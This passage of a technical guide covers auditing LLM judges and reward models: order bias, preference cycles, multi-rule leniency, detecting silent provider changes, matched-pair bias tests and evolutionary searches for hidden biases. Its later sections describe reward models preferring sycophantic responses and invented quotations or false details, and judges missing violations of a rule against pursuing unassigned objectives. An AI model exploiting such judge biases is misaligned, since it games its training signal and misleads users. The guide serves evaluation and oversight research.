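| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of all 17 judges, yet more than a third of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers. An audit that only repeated identical calls would have rated it the best.

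Even the direction of the bias can change with the task. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two school texts was easier to understand. When its verdict depended on the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time. On pairs of student essays, the figure was 3%. A published figure for a judge is therefore a poor substitute for a swap test on the user's own material.

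The two responses in each test pair should also differ. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of identical responses and found an order bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those judges could answer "tie", which is the obvious answer for identical texts, so the test may miss a bias that affects close but different responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, changed about a fifth of its verdicts in the table above.

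The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and combine the results. If the interface returns token probabilities, the user can average them as log odds. Let d be the log odds that the judge would prefer X to Y without any order effect, and b the advantage of coming first. The log odds for X are then d + b when X comes first and d − b when it comes second, so

$$\frac{(d + b) + (d - b)}{2} = d$$

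Suppose X wins with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The log odds are 1.39 and −0.20, which average to 0.59, a probability of about 0.64. Half their difference, 0.79, is the order effect. Averaging cancels this effect exactly only if it is the same size in both orders. *DIAL* (2026) describes the same idea for a whole dataset, with the order effect as an extra term in a Bradley-Terry model.

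If the judge returns only verdicts, the user can keep those that stay the same after the swap and record the rest as ties. In the example of 1,000 pairs, this leaves 700 decisions and 300 ties. Soumik found that this method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 percentage points, but the increase was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

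Both remedies double the cost. At the earlier estimate of 5.6 cents per comparison with Claude Fable 5.2, judging 1,000 pairs in both orders would cost about $112. Randomising the order costs nothing extra and removes the bias from an average over many pairs, but each verdict still depends on the order in which the judge saw that pair.

Brocai and Becker point out that, under the Bradley-Terry model, flips between nearly equal responses are expected and barely affect a ranking. They compared the consistency of six judges with how accurately each reproduced human rankings of the two sets of texts. Consistency on pairs that humans had ranked far apart correlated strongly with accuracy (0.90). The correlation for all pairs was weaker (0.56) and not statistically significant, though with only 12 data points the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, an auditor can learn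 more from the swap test by including some pairs of clearly unequal quality, such as responses from a strong model and a very weak one, and reporting flips on those pairs separately.

Close pairs deserve more attention when the judge will be used to train a policy or choose among N samples. In both cases the responses come from the same model and are often similar, so an order effect can decide many of the comparisons.

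### Cycles

A judge's preferences form a cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking can agree with all three verdicts. To look for cycles, the auditor needs at least three responses to the same prompt and a verdict on every pair. Eight responses give 28 pairs and 56 triples. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three comparisons are cycles.

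*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo gave contradictory preferences in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases, most often when all three models being compared were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 21% to 23% of cases, close to the rate expected from coin flips. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports contradiction rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

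Order bias causes some cycles, and Xu and colleagues found more of them where order effects were larger. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles from verdicts that had all stayed the same when the answers' order was swapped. This may be because the judge weighs different qualities in different comparisons. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for completeness.

An average may not show which documents have the cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. These percentages make the problem sound worse than it is, because a document counts even if only one of its 56 triples is a cycle. For the worst document, however, 30% of one judge's triples were cycles, which is more than coin flips would be expected to produce.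 A user could reasonably discard all of that judge's verdicts on that document.

The treatment of ties also matters. Brocai and Becker recorded order-dependent verdicts as ties and then found almost no strict cycles. Far more often, the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. A sensible judge can do this if the differences between A and B and between B and C are each too small for it to detect, but the difference between A and C is large enough. An audit should therefore report these cases separately from strict cycles.

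Cycles are most harmful when a leaderboard compares every model with a single baseline, because the ranking then depends on the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models against each of the 20 in turn, and only 20% kept the same rank throughout. They propose a round-robin instead, which compares every pair of models and uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into scores. This raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4%, a small gain for many more comparisons. They also describe a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model mainly with models of similar strength, and it performs almost as well.

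### One rule alone and among many

Many judges apply a long list of rules in a single call, and the other rules on the list can change how a judge applies each one. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, call this multi-rule inconsistency. In one of their examples, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and an AI model calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Given only a rule against regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke it, but given the same rule among 56 others, it found no violations.

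The Princeton team tested six judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 500 conversations. They used 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, and repeated every call five times. In the separate condition, a judge received one rule per call and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the response violated it. In the combined condition, it received all 57 rules, answered for each one and then gave an overall verdict. If breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, the overall verdict should be "yes" whenever at least one separate answer is "yes".

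The judges' overall verdicts often conflicted with their separate answers about each rule. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the judge, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. For each judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change in how often the judge found a violation, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Within a single response, the overall verdict almost always matched the judge's own rule-by-rule answers. The judges could therefore combine their findings correctly, and the conflicts arose because they reached different findings about the same rule in different responses.

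Some of the growth in inconsistency from two rules to 57 probably comes from having more chances for error. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate calls and the errors are independent, 57 calls would produce at least one false alarm in 68% of harmless conversations, and a correct overall verdict of "no violation" would then count as inconsistent. The rule-by-rule comparison avoids this accumulation, but it cannot show whether the strict or the lenient answer is right without human labels. Many of the largest changes involved style rules such as "Be creative", which a judge may reasonably apply less strictly when it is also given the competing rules.

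Leniency is more worrying for rules that are meant to be absolute. One such rule forbids the model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given. All six judges found fewer violations of it when it appeared in the full set of rules than when they judged it separately. In another version, the team told the judges which rules took priority. Even when the team counted only missed violations of the 20 highest-ranking rules, plus any overall violation that no separate answer supported, every judge was inconsistent in at least 20% of conversations.

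Liao and colleagues tried several fixes:

- **Changing the prompt.** Requiring an answer for every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Stating the priority of each rule also helped three judges and made the same two worse.
- **Training the judge.** Reinforcement learning cut Gemma-4-31B's inconsistency from 71% to 38% on new conversations. It rewarded overall verdicts that matched the separate answers, so it taught consistency with those answers, right or wrong. It also required the weights.
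- **Rewriting the rules.** An automated system revised the rules to make them less ambiguous, adding explicit priorities and exemptions. The two best revisions made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent and made 4% inconsistent. The team tested this only with Gemma-4-31B, which had also written the revisions.

A user of a closed judge can rewrite the rules, but someone should check that the new version means the same as the old one. A more direct safeguard is to give each essential rule its own call. Doing this for all 57 rules would take 57 times as many calls, so most users would reserve it for the rules that must never be broken. Users should also check whether the order of the rules affects the results, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of criteria in a rubric can shift a judge's scores.

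### Changes by the provider

Providers can change a model without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes at 29 of 189 interfaces monitored hourly for more than four months. Faults in a provider's systems can also change how a model behaves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

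The simplest way to detect changes in a closed judge is to rerun a fixed set of pairs on a schedule. Running the set twice on the first day measures how much the verdicts vary when the model hasn't changed. If those two runs disagree on 30 of 500 pairs and a run three months later disagrees with the first on 55, noise is an unlikely explanation. It helps to include some close pairs, because a small change in the model will flip their verdicts first.

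Verdicts contain little information, however, and a judge's written justifications contain much more. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that uses the full text to check whether two interfaces serve the same model. The same test can compare one interface at two dates:

1. Send the same prompts on both dates with the same settings, and collect about 10 answers to each prompt each time.
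2. For two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same character or token. This is their similarity.
3. Calculate the average similarity among the old answers, among the new answers, and between old and new.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. If the model hasn't changed, the result should be close to zero.
5. Shuffle the "old" and "new" labels many times and repeat the calculation. The share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

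Suppose the old answers match each other at 12 positions on average, the new answers match each other at 13, and old answers match new ones at 10. The result is 12 + 13 − (2 × 10) = 5. If 9 of 1,000 shuffles give 5 or more, the p-value is about 0.01, and the user has good evidence of a change.

In simulations that compared tokens, using 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked a model. It is less sensitive when comparing characters, which are often all that a user of a closed model can compare. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial interfaces for Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar. A result of "no difference" is weaker evidence, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out, because the test covers only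 the prompts in the sample.

Chauvin and colleagues cut the cost of monitoring about thirtyfold by looking for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the response. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change to the model can change which one it outputs. But the method needs a low temperature setting, so it does not suit the recent reasoning models that do not allow one.

Frequent checks make false alarms likely. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a sequential test, which accumulates evidence across checks and accounts for the repeated testing. A user without such a test can set a stricter threshold and confirm any alarm with fresh answers. A confirmed change may affect only the wording of the justifications, so the user should then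 rerun the order and rule tests to see whether the verdicts changed too.

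## Testing for a suspected bias with matched pairs

To test whether a judge consistently prefers a feature such as length, an auditor needs matched pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. If the judge regularly prefers the version with the feature and people don't, the judge is biased. The method needs only scores or verdicts, so it works on any closed model. However, the auditor must already suspect a particular feature. "Finding biases nobody has named" covers how to search for unsuspected ones.

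*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used an early version of this test, a "repetitive list" attack that pads a response with repetition. A judge failed if it preferred the padded response to the original. All the judges were vulnerable to some degree, though GPT-4 was much less so than the others. The same judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so that easier test alone would not have revealed the problem.

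Comparing the average scores of existing responses that do and don't have the feature is not a reliable substitute for matched pairs, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains. If the negative film reviews in a dataset happen to contain more typing errors, a reward model that penalizes errors but not negative sentiment will appear to penalize negative reviews. More elaborate statistics don't necessarily help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that ordinary comparisons cannot separate a response's quality from the judge's bias towards it, so a "correction" estimated from them only reflects the analyst's assumptions. Order bias is an exception, because the auditor can swap the order and keep the responses the same. Matched pairs allow a similar comparison for other features.

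### Running the test

1. Define the feature narrowly enough that two people would agree on whether a response has it. "Longer" is too vague, because a longer response may contain more information. "At least 50% more words and no new facts" is better.
2. Take prompts from the judge's actual work and produce two responses to each, one with the feature and one without. A language model usually does the rewriting. For a feature such as Markdown formatting, a script is safer because it leaves the words alone.
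3. Check that nothing else changed, by measuring what can be measured and reading a sample of pairs in full.
4. Submit the pairs, in both orders if the model is a pairwise judge.
5. Estimate the effect, with an interval.
6. Ask people to choose between the same responses, without telling them which feature is under test.

The reading in the third step can catch faults that statistical tests miss. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in Turkish and English in which a limit on output length cut some of the deliberately false answers to a few words. The judging results then showed a 32-point difference that was statistically robust but completely spurious. No one noticed the fault until someone read the raw texts.

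For a scalar reward model, the effect is the mean score difference:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here y⁺ is the version with the feature and y⁻ is the version without it. The standard error is the standard deviation of the n differences divided by √n. If 400 pairs have a mean difference of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.075 and the 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.45. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.30 gives the version with the feature a 57% chance of being preferred. Reward models use different scales, so anyone comparing several of them should first convert the differences to standard deviations, as Reber and colleagues do.

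For a pairwise judge, the effect is the win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature. If the judge prefers that version in 248 of 400 pairs, the win rate is 62%. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 57% to 67%. The interval excludes 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Halving its width would take 1,600 pairs.

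The n in this calculation is the number of pairs. Judging each pair in both orders takes 800 calls but doesn't provide 800 independent observations. A pair whose verdict depends on the order can count as half a win. The simple formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the judge picks the response with the feature in 30 pairs out of 30, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 89% to 100%.

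The analysis should compare responses only within pairs, so if a call fails for one response, the auditor should drop both. For example, in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which covers AI decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, the wording of the instructions seemed to change how the models treated different racial groups, but the effect vanished when the analysis compared the same applications under each wording. The paper also recommends a planted control, which is a difference the auditor introduces on purpose. If the test misses that difference, its failure to find the suspected bias is only weak evidence that the bias is absent.

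### Comparing the judge with people

A win rate of 62% isn't necessarily a bias, because people may like the feature too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore measure two things. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the feature, which for a pairwise judge is the win rate. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority. Suppose people judge the same 400 pairs:

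| | People prefer the feature | People prefer the plain version | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge prefers the feature | 150 | 98 | 248 |
| Judge prefers the plain version | 30 | 122 | 152 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

The judge's skew is 62% and the human skew is 45%, a gap of 17 points. Miscalibration is (98 + 30) / 400, or 32%. The gap depends only on the two cells where the judge and the people disagree. If b is 98 and c is 30, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

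$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This comes to 2.7 points, so the 95% interval for the gap is about 12 to 22 points.

The gap is a better measure of bias than miscalibration, which also includes disagreements unrelated to the feature. Two groups of people would also disagree on some pairs, so an auditor can have a second group judge a sample to find out how much of the 32% is ordinary disagreement. But the gap alone can also be misleading, because a judge and a group of people could each prefer the feature in half the pairs and still disagree about every pair.

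Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for bias toward five features: length, structure (lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature and chose questions that suited it. For sycophancy, for example, they used questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o wrote the responses, and three people judged each pair. The study tested four open-weight reward models and three closed judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

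The models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time. The stronger preference for structure doesn't mean a worse bias, because people liked lists too. The reward models' miscalibration on structure was only about 15%, the lowest of the five features, while on vagueness and jargon it was above 50%, which is worse than chance. The closed judges preferred sycophantic responses in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people did so in about half. Across all the features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

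With 100 pairs per feature, a skew of 60% has an interval of about 50% to 70%, so the length result is weak evidence by itself. The treatment of ties also makes the models look somewhat worse. People could choose "tie", but the miscalibration formula counts every pair without a human majority for the feature as a preference for the plain version. If people tied on 20 pairs and split the other 80 evenly, their skew would be 40%, and an unbiased model that had to choose would appear to favour the feature by 10 points. Counting each tie as half a preference for the feature avoids this.

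The team also fine-tuned reward models on examples that penalised each feature, which requires the weights. Miscalibration fell for length, jargon and vagueness but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already favoured sycophancy less than people did, so the training pushed them further from human preference. An auditor who measured only the skew, which fell, would have counted this as a success.

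### JudgeBiasBench

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) test whether a feature can make a judge pick a response that people consider worse. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of responses that people have ranked. For seven of its twelve biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both responses, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. The other five tests add a statement of identity, change the surrounding text or reverse the order of the responses. The team discards any pair with altered responses for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference no longer matches the human one. This leaves 291 to 500 pairs per bias.

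The bias sensitivity rate is the percentage of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. The table gives this rate for two closed judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini), an open-weight judge and a scalar reward model.

| Bias | What the test adds | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Qwen3-8B | Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Extra words in the worse response | 11.2 | 30.5 | 41.2 | 15.5 |
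| Authority | Citations in the worse response | 3.1 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| Beauty | Attractive formatting in the worse response | 22.1 | 13.7 | 22.4 | 20.4 |
| Assertiveness | Confident wording in the worse response | 5.9 | 10.3 | 17.7 | 6.3 |
| Sycophancy | Agreement or flattery in the worse response | 8.1 | 14.8 | 26.9 | 13.7 |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone in the worse response | 5.5 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
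| Concreteness | Figures and technical terms in the worse response | 1.7 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 7.9 |
| Gender | "I am a woman" or similar in the better response | 10.3 | 18.9 | 21.7 | 15.2 |
| Race | "I am black" or similar in the better response | 12.7 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 21.1 |
| Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer the worse response | 19.5 | 8.8 | 21.7 | – |
| Superficial reflection | "Wait, wait, wait" before the worse response | 11.9 | 8.5 | 7.1 | – |
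| Position | The worse response comes first | 9.6 | 9.1 | 45.8 | – |
| Overall | | 10.2 | 12.3 | 22.2 | 11.4 |

The last three tests don't apply to scalar reward models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed judge, had an overall rate of 35.2%. Prometheus, an open-weight model fine-tuned for judging, had the worst rate, 42.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was a poor guide to robustness. Two reward models that were both right about 83% of the time before any changes had overall rates of 11.4% and 23.3%.

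These rates overstate the net effect of the biases because they count only the verdicts that changed for the worse. A noisy judge would change some correct verdicts to wrong ones even if the pairs had stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell by 21.5 points. But the checking step may hide some of the bias, since it removes pairs that fool Gemini 2.5 Pro and would probably fool similar judges too.

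All the closed judges in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful for choosing which features to test than for predicting how a current judge will perform.

### When the rewriter changes more than the feature

A language model that rewrites a response to change one feature often changes others. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. An auditor may then attribute a change in score to the feature when the corrected typos caused it.

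Their remedy is to rewrite twice. The first rewrite removes the feature and the second puts it back (or the other way round, if the original lacked it). The auditor then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so both have corrected spelling. If Re(y, 0) is response y rewritten without the feature and Re(y, 1) is y rewritten with it, the estimate for a response that originally had the feature is

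$$\delta = r(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - r(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0))$$

The auditor averages δ over many responses to get the effect. If the judge is pairwise, the auditor submits the two rewrites as the pair, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

To test the method, the team chose a feature that shouldn't affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typing errors to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Over the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate got worse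 as the team added more errors, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. These assumptions are easy to meet for typing errors but harder to meet for length. A model may add facts when it lengthens a response and drop them when it shortens one, so that the longer version contains more facts in every pair. A second rewrite doesn't fix this, so an auditor has to read the pairs to find the problem.

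Using several rewriters also gives some protection against conclusions that depend on one kind of edit. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) applied one correction for formatting to three new kinds of edit. It overcorrected the first, reduced the effect of the second and increased the effect of the third, so an audit with only one kind of edit could have supported any of three conclusions. The rewriters can be models from different companies, or at least the same model with different instructions. A rewriter from the judge's own family is a poor choice for single rewrites, because judges may favour text written by the same model.

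Double rewriting can change the conclusions about real reward models. For several leading ones, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than a comparison of existing long and short responses had suggested. An audit that relies on existing responses may therefore report a length bias several times too large. Reber and colleagues also propose that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That is probably too general, because o4-mini lost 30.5% of its correct verdicts in JudgeBiasBench's length test, where both responses are rewrites.

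Adding a feature to responses that lack it can also have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it. Reber and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which effect matters. If the concern is that a policy will learn to pad its answers, the effect of adding length to concise answers matters most. Neither effect predicts exactly what a policy will learn, and some models pass pair tests but still favour biased responses in use (see "Training against a judge that cannot be edited").

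### How a rating scale can create a bias

Many judges rate responses from 1 to 5, and the cap at 5 can make a judge look biased when it treats all responses alike. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a judge penalizes jargon more in model A's responses than in model B's. The judge takes off two points for jargon from either model, but model B's responses are better, and the judge would give the versions without jargon a 6 if the scale allowed it. Model B's scores therefore drop only from 5 to 4, which makes the judge look harsher on jargon from model A.

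| Response from | Underlying score, plain | Underlying score, with jargon | Printed ratings | Apparent penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 4 | 2 | 4 and 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 6 | 4 | 5 and 4 | 1 |

The judge appears to penalize model A twice as much, but the whole difference comes from the scale's maximum score. A maximum can also hide a real bias. If extra length would otherwise raise every response's score by a point, responses already at 5 will show no effect.

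Rounding causes a similar problem. Raising an underlying score by 0.4 changes the printed rating from 3 to 4 if the score starts at 3.2, but leaves it at 4 if the score starts at 3.6. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) simulated data in which the influences on a score added up, then rounded the scores to a fixed scale. In 19 of 20 settings, a statistical test set to a 5% false-alarm rate found differences between groups more than 5% of the time. These differences exist in the printed ratings but not in the underlying scores.

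A scale can have the same problem at the bottom. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots encourage users to form one-sided attachments to them, and uses two AI judges to compare test conversations with control conversations. One judge rarely gave a 0, so its average for the controls was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the other judge. This shrank the differences between test and control, and reversed them for the two Claude models, which had the lowest control scores. The judges still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order (correlation 0.98).

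The simplest way for an auditor to check for these artefacts is to report the share of ratings at each end of the scale, separately for each version. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of human attitudes, found nearly equal shares at the maximum in its two conditions, 27.4% and 27.6%. It also fitted a Tobit model, which treats a rating of 5 as "5 or more", and got the same estimate as before. Another check is to repeat the analysis without the responses near the limit. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this after finding that judges gave lower ratings when they had seen an earlier score. Among the remaining responses, the average drop was still 0.23 points, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.34, so the ceiling could not be the whole explanation.

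It is often easier to avoid the limit by using responses of middling quality, or by asking a pairwise judge to choose between the two versions. Win rates are also bounded, though, so a shift of 0.49 in the log odds raises a win rate of 50% to 62% but one of 90% only to about 94%. Anyone comparing changes in win rates should therefore measure them in log odds. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, give similar advice for economic data with limited ranges, calling the usual subtraction of one difference from another "problematic". Most scalar reward models avoid these problems because their scores are unbounded.

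### Effects that depend on the prompt

A judge might prefer the longer response in 70% of pairs about open-ended questions and in 30% of pairs about simple facts. With equal numbers of each, longer responses would win 50% of the time overall, and the judge would look unbiased. Fronset's *Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability* (2026), which reports on the company's own benchmark, has some signs of this pattern. On one document-analysis task, the answers its judges picked averaged 6,422 tokens and the answers they rejected averaged 3,405. On language detection, the picked answers averaged 58 tokens and the rejected ones 268. These were ordinary answers, not matched pairs, so the longer analyses may have been better, and a 268-token language-detection answer probably contained something unnecessary.

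An audit should therefore include each kind of prompt the judge will face and report the effect for each, which takes more pairs. If an auditor divides 400 pairs equally among four types of prompt, each win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. If the win rates on two of the types were 70% and 50%, the interval for the 20-point difference would be roughly 7 to 33 points.

Choosing the prompt types before looking at the results prevents the auditor from picking whichever grouping gives the largest difference. Even so, testing twelve features on four prompt types means 48 tests, and an unbiased judge would fail two or three of them by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A surprising result for a single prompt type therefore needs a second test on fresh pairs before anyone acts on it.

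## Finding biases nobody has named

A matched-pair test can only find a bias that someone already suspects, and few auditors would think to check whether a reward model gives higher scores to responses with extra spaces between words. Two methods from early 2026 search for unsuspected biases using only a model's outputs. One proposes individual features and tests each by rewriting responses. The other looks for a written rubric that reproduces the model's preferences as a whole.

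### Evolutionary search

Wang and colleagues, who found the spacing bias in Skywork-V2-8B, define a bias with two quantities. For a feature A, R(A) is the reward model's mean score difference over matched pairs, and J(A) is the feature's win rate when a second model judges the same pairs, counting ties as half. A feature is a bias if

$$R(A) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5$$

In other words, the reward model likes it and the judge dislikes it. The judge in their main experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

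They search one topic at a time because a model's preferences can change with the topic. Out of seven formatting features, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text on a broad mix of prompts, but on requests for how-to guides it favoured lists as well. The team wrote 20 topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories, and had language models write the prompts. For each topic, the search works like this:

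1. Six open-weight models write responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. A language model sees several responses to one prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that separate them. The team doesn't mention biases, so that the model won't just list well-known ones. They also reverse the scores, so the model looks for features of apparently bad responses that the reward model in fact liked.
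3. A language model groups similar suggestions, leaving 64 features.
4. GPT-5-mini rewrites responses to add each feature, and the reward model scores the results. The search drops up to 40% of the features, those with the lowest R(A). The judge then compares the remaining pairs, and the search drops up to 30% more, those with the highest J(A).
5. The search keeps the best 16 features, and a language model writes four variations on each. Steps 4 and 5 repeat for five rounds and 320 features in total, and the last round keeps ten.

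"Best" in step 5 means closest to the Pareto frontier. A feature is on the frontier if no other feature has both a higher R(A) and a lower J(A). The search takes everything on the frontier, then finds the frontier of what is left, and continues until it has enough. The history of the spacing bias illustrates why this matters:

| Round | Feature | R(A) | J(A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
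| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps separating the words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in place of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalized the first two features, so a search that ranked features by R(A) alone would probably have dropped them. This search kept them because the judge almost never preferred them. The whole line began with one sampled response that contained a typo.

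Wang and colleagues also tried fewer rounds with the same total of 320 features. Five rounds did best and one round did worst, but they ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence that the evolutionary part is worth the trouble.

### Weeding out lucky candidates

The search measures each feature on 16 or 32 prompts at a time and keeps those that do well, so luck inflates their estimates. The team therefore retested these features on new prompts, with rewrites by three models from different companies. A feature passed if R(A) was above 0 and J(A) was below 0.5, with both results significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of features tested. The team then removed duplicates and features that people would not mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

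The final, stricter test used a third set of prompts. It required evidence from at least two of the three rewriters, because one might have changed something besides the feature. The team used a partial conjunction test, which sets aside the smallest of the three p-values and doubles the next smallest. They then multiplied the result by 17, the number of candidates, and required it to be below 0.01.

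Suppose the three rewriters give p-values of 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.30. Doubling the middle value and multiplying by 17 gives 0.0068, so the feature passes even though one rewriter showed no significant effect. If the middle value were 0.01, the result would be 0.34 and the feature would fail, no matter how strong the first rewriter's evidence was. A feature had to pass for both the reward model and the judge, and 10 of the 17 did.

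The 17 candidates included ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have run a search about an event that never happened, and telling someone who wants to break a rule which mistakes usually get people caught. Another was quoting a named official or agency without a citation. In one pair, a user asked whether an update had secretly enabled cross-platform play in a video game. The original response said it could not verify this, and the rewrite added an invented quotation from the game's developer.

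The team suspected that the quotations were part of a wider preference, so they wrote a broader feature by hand to cover any specific, false details about a made-up event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge preferred the invented details in only 16% of pairs. An auditor should therefore treat the wording of a discovered feature as a starting point, read the pairs behind it, and test broader versions.

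Some false discoveries can pass all these tests. To save money, the team compared original responses with single rewrites. If all three rewriters made the same unwanted change, their results would agree on a bias that doesn't exist.

### What the search can miss

Wang and colleagues planted biases to see how often the first step misses one. They chose three features that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. They used one reward model as both the reward model and the judge. When a response had the feature, they added a fixed amount to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores.

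The language model could still suggest the planted feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the feature, because it then had little to compare. Each estimate comes from only ten runs, and the test covers the initial suggestions, not the whole search.

The search is therefore likely to find a common feature with a strong effect, but it can miss a rare one. Later rounds sometimes reach a rare feature through a chain of variations, as they did with triple spaces, but not reliably. Auditors can improve their chances by sampling more varied responses in the first step. If the reward model will be used to train a policy, some of those responses should come from that policy, because training will amplify its tendencies.

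### Using another model as the standard

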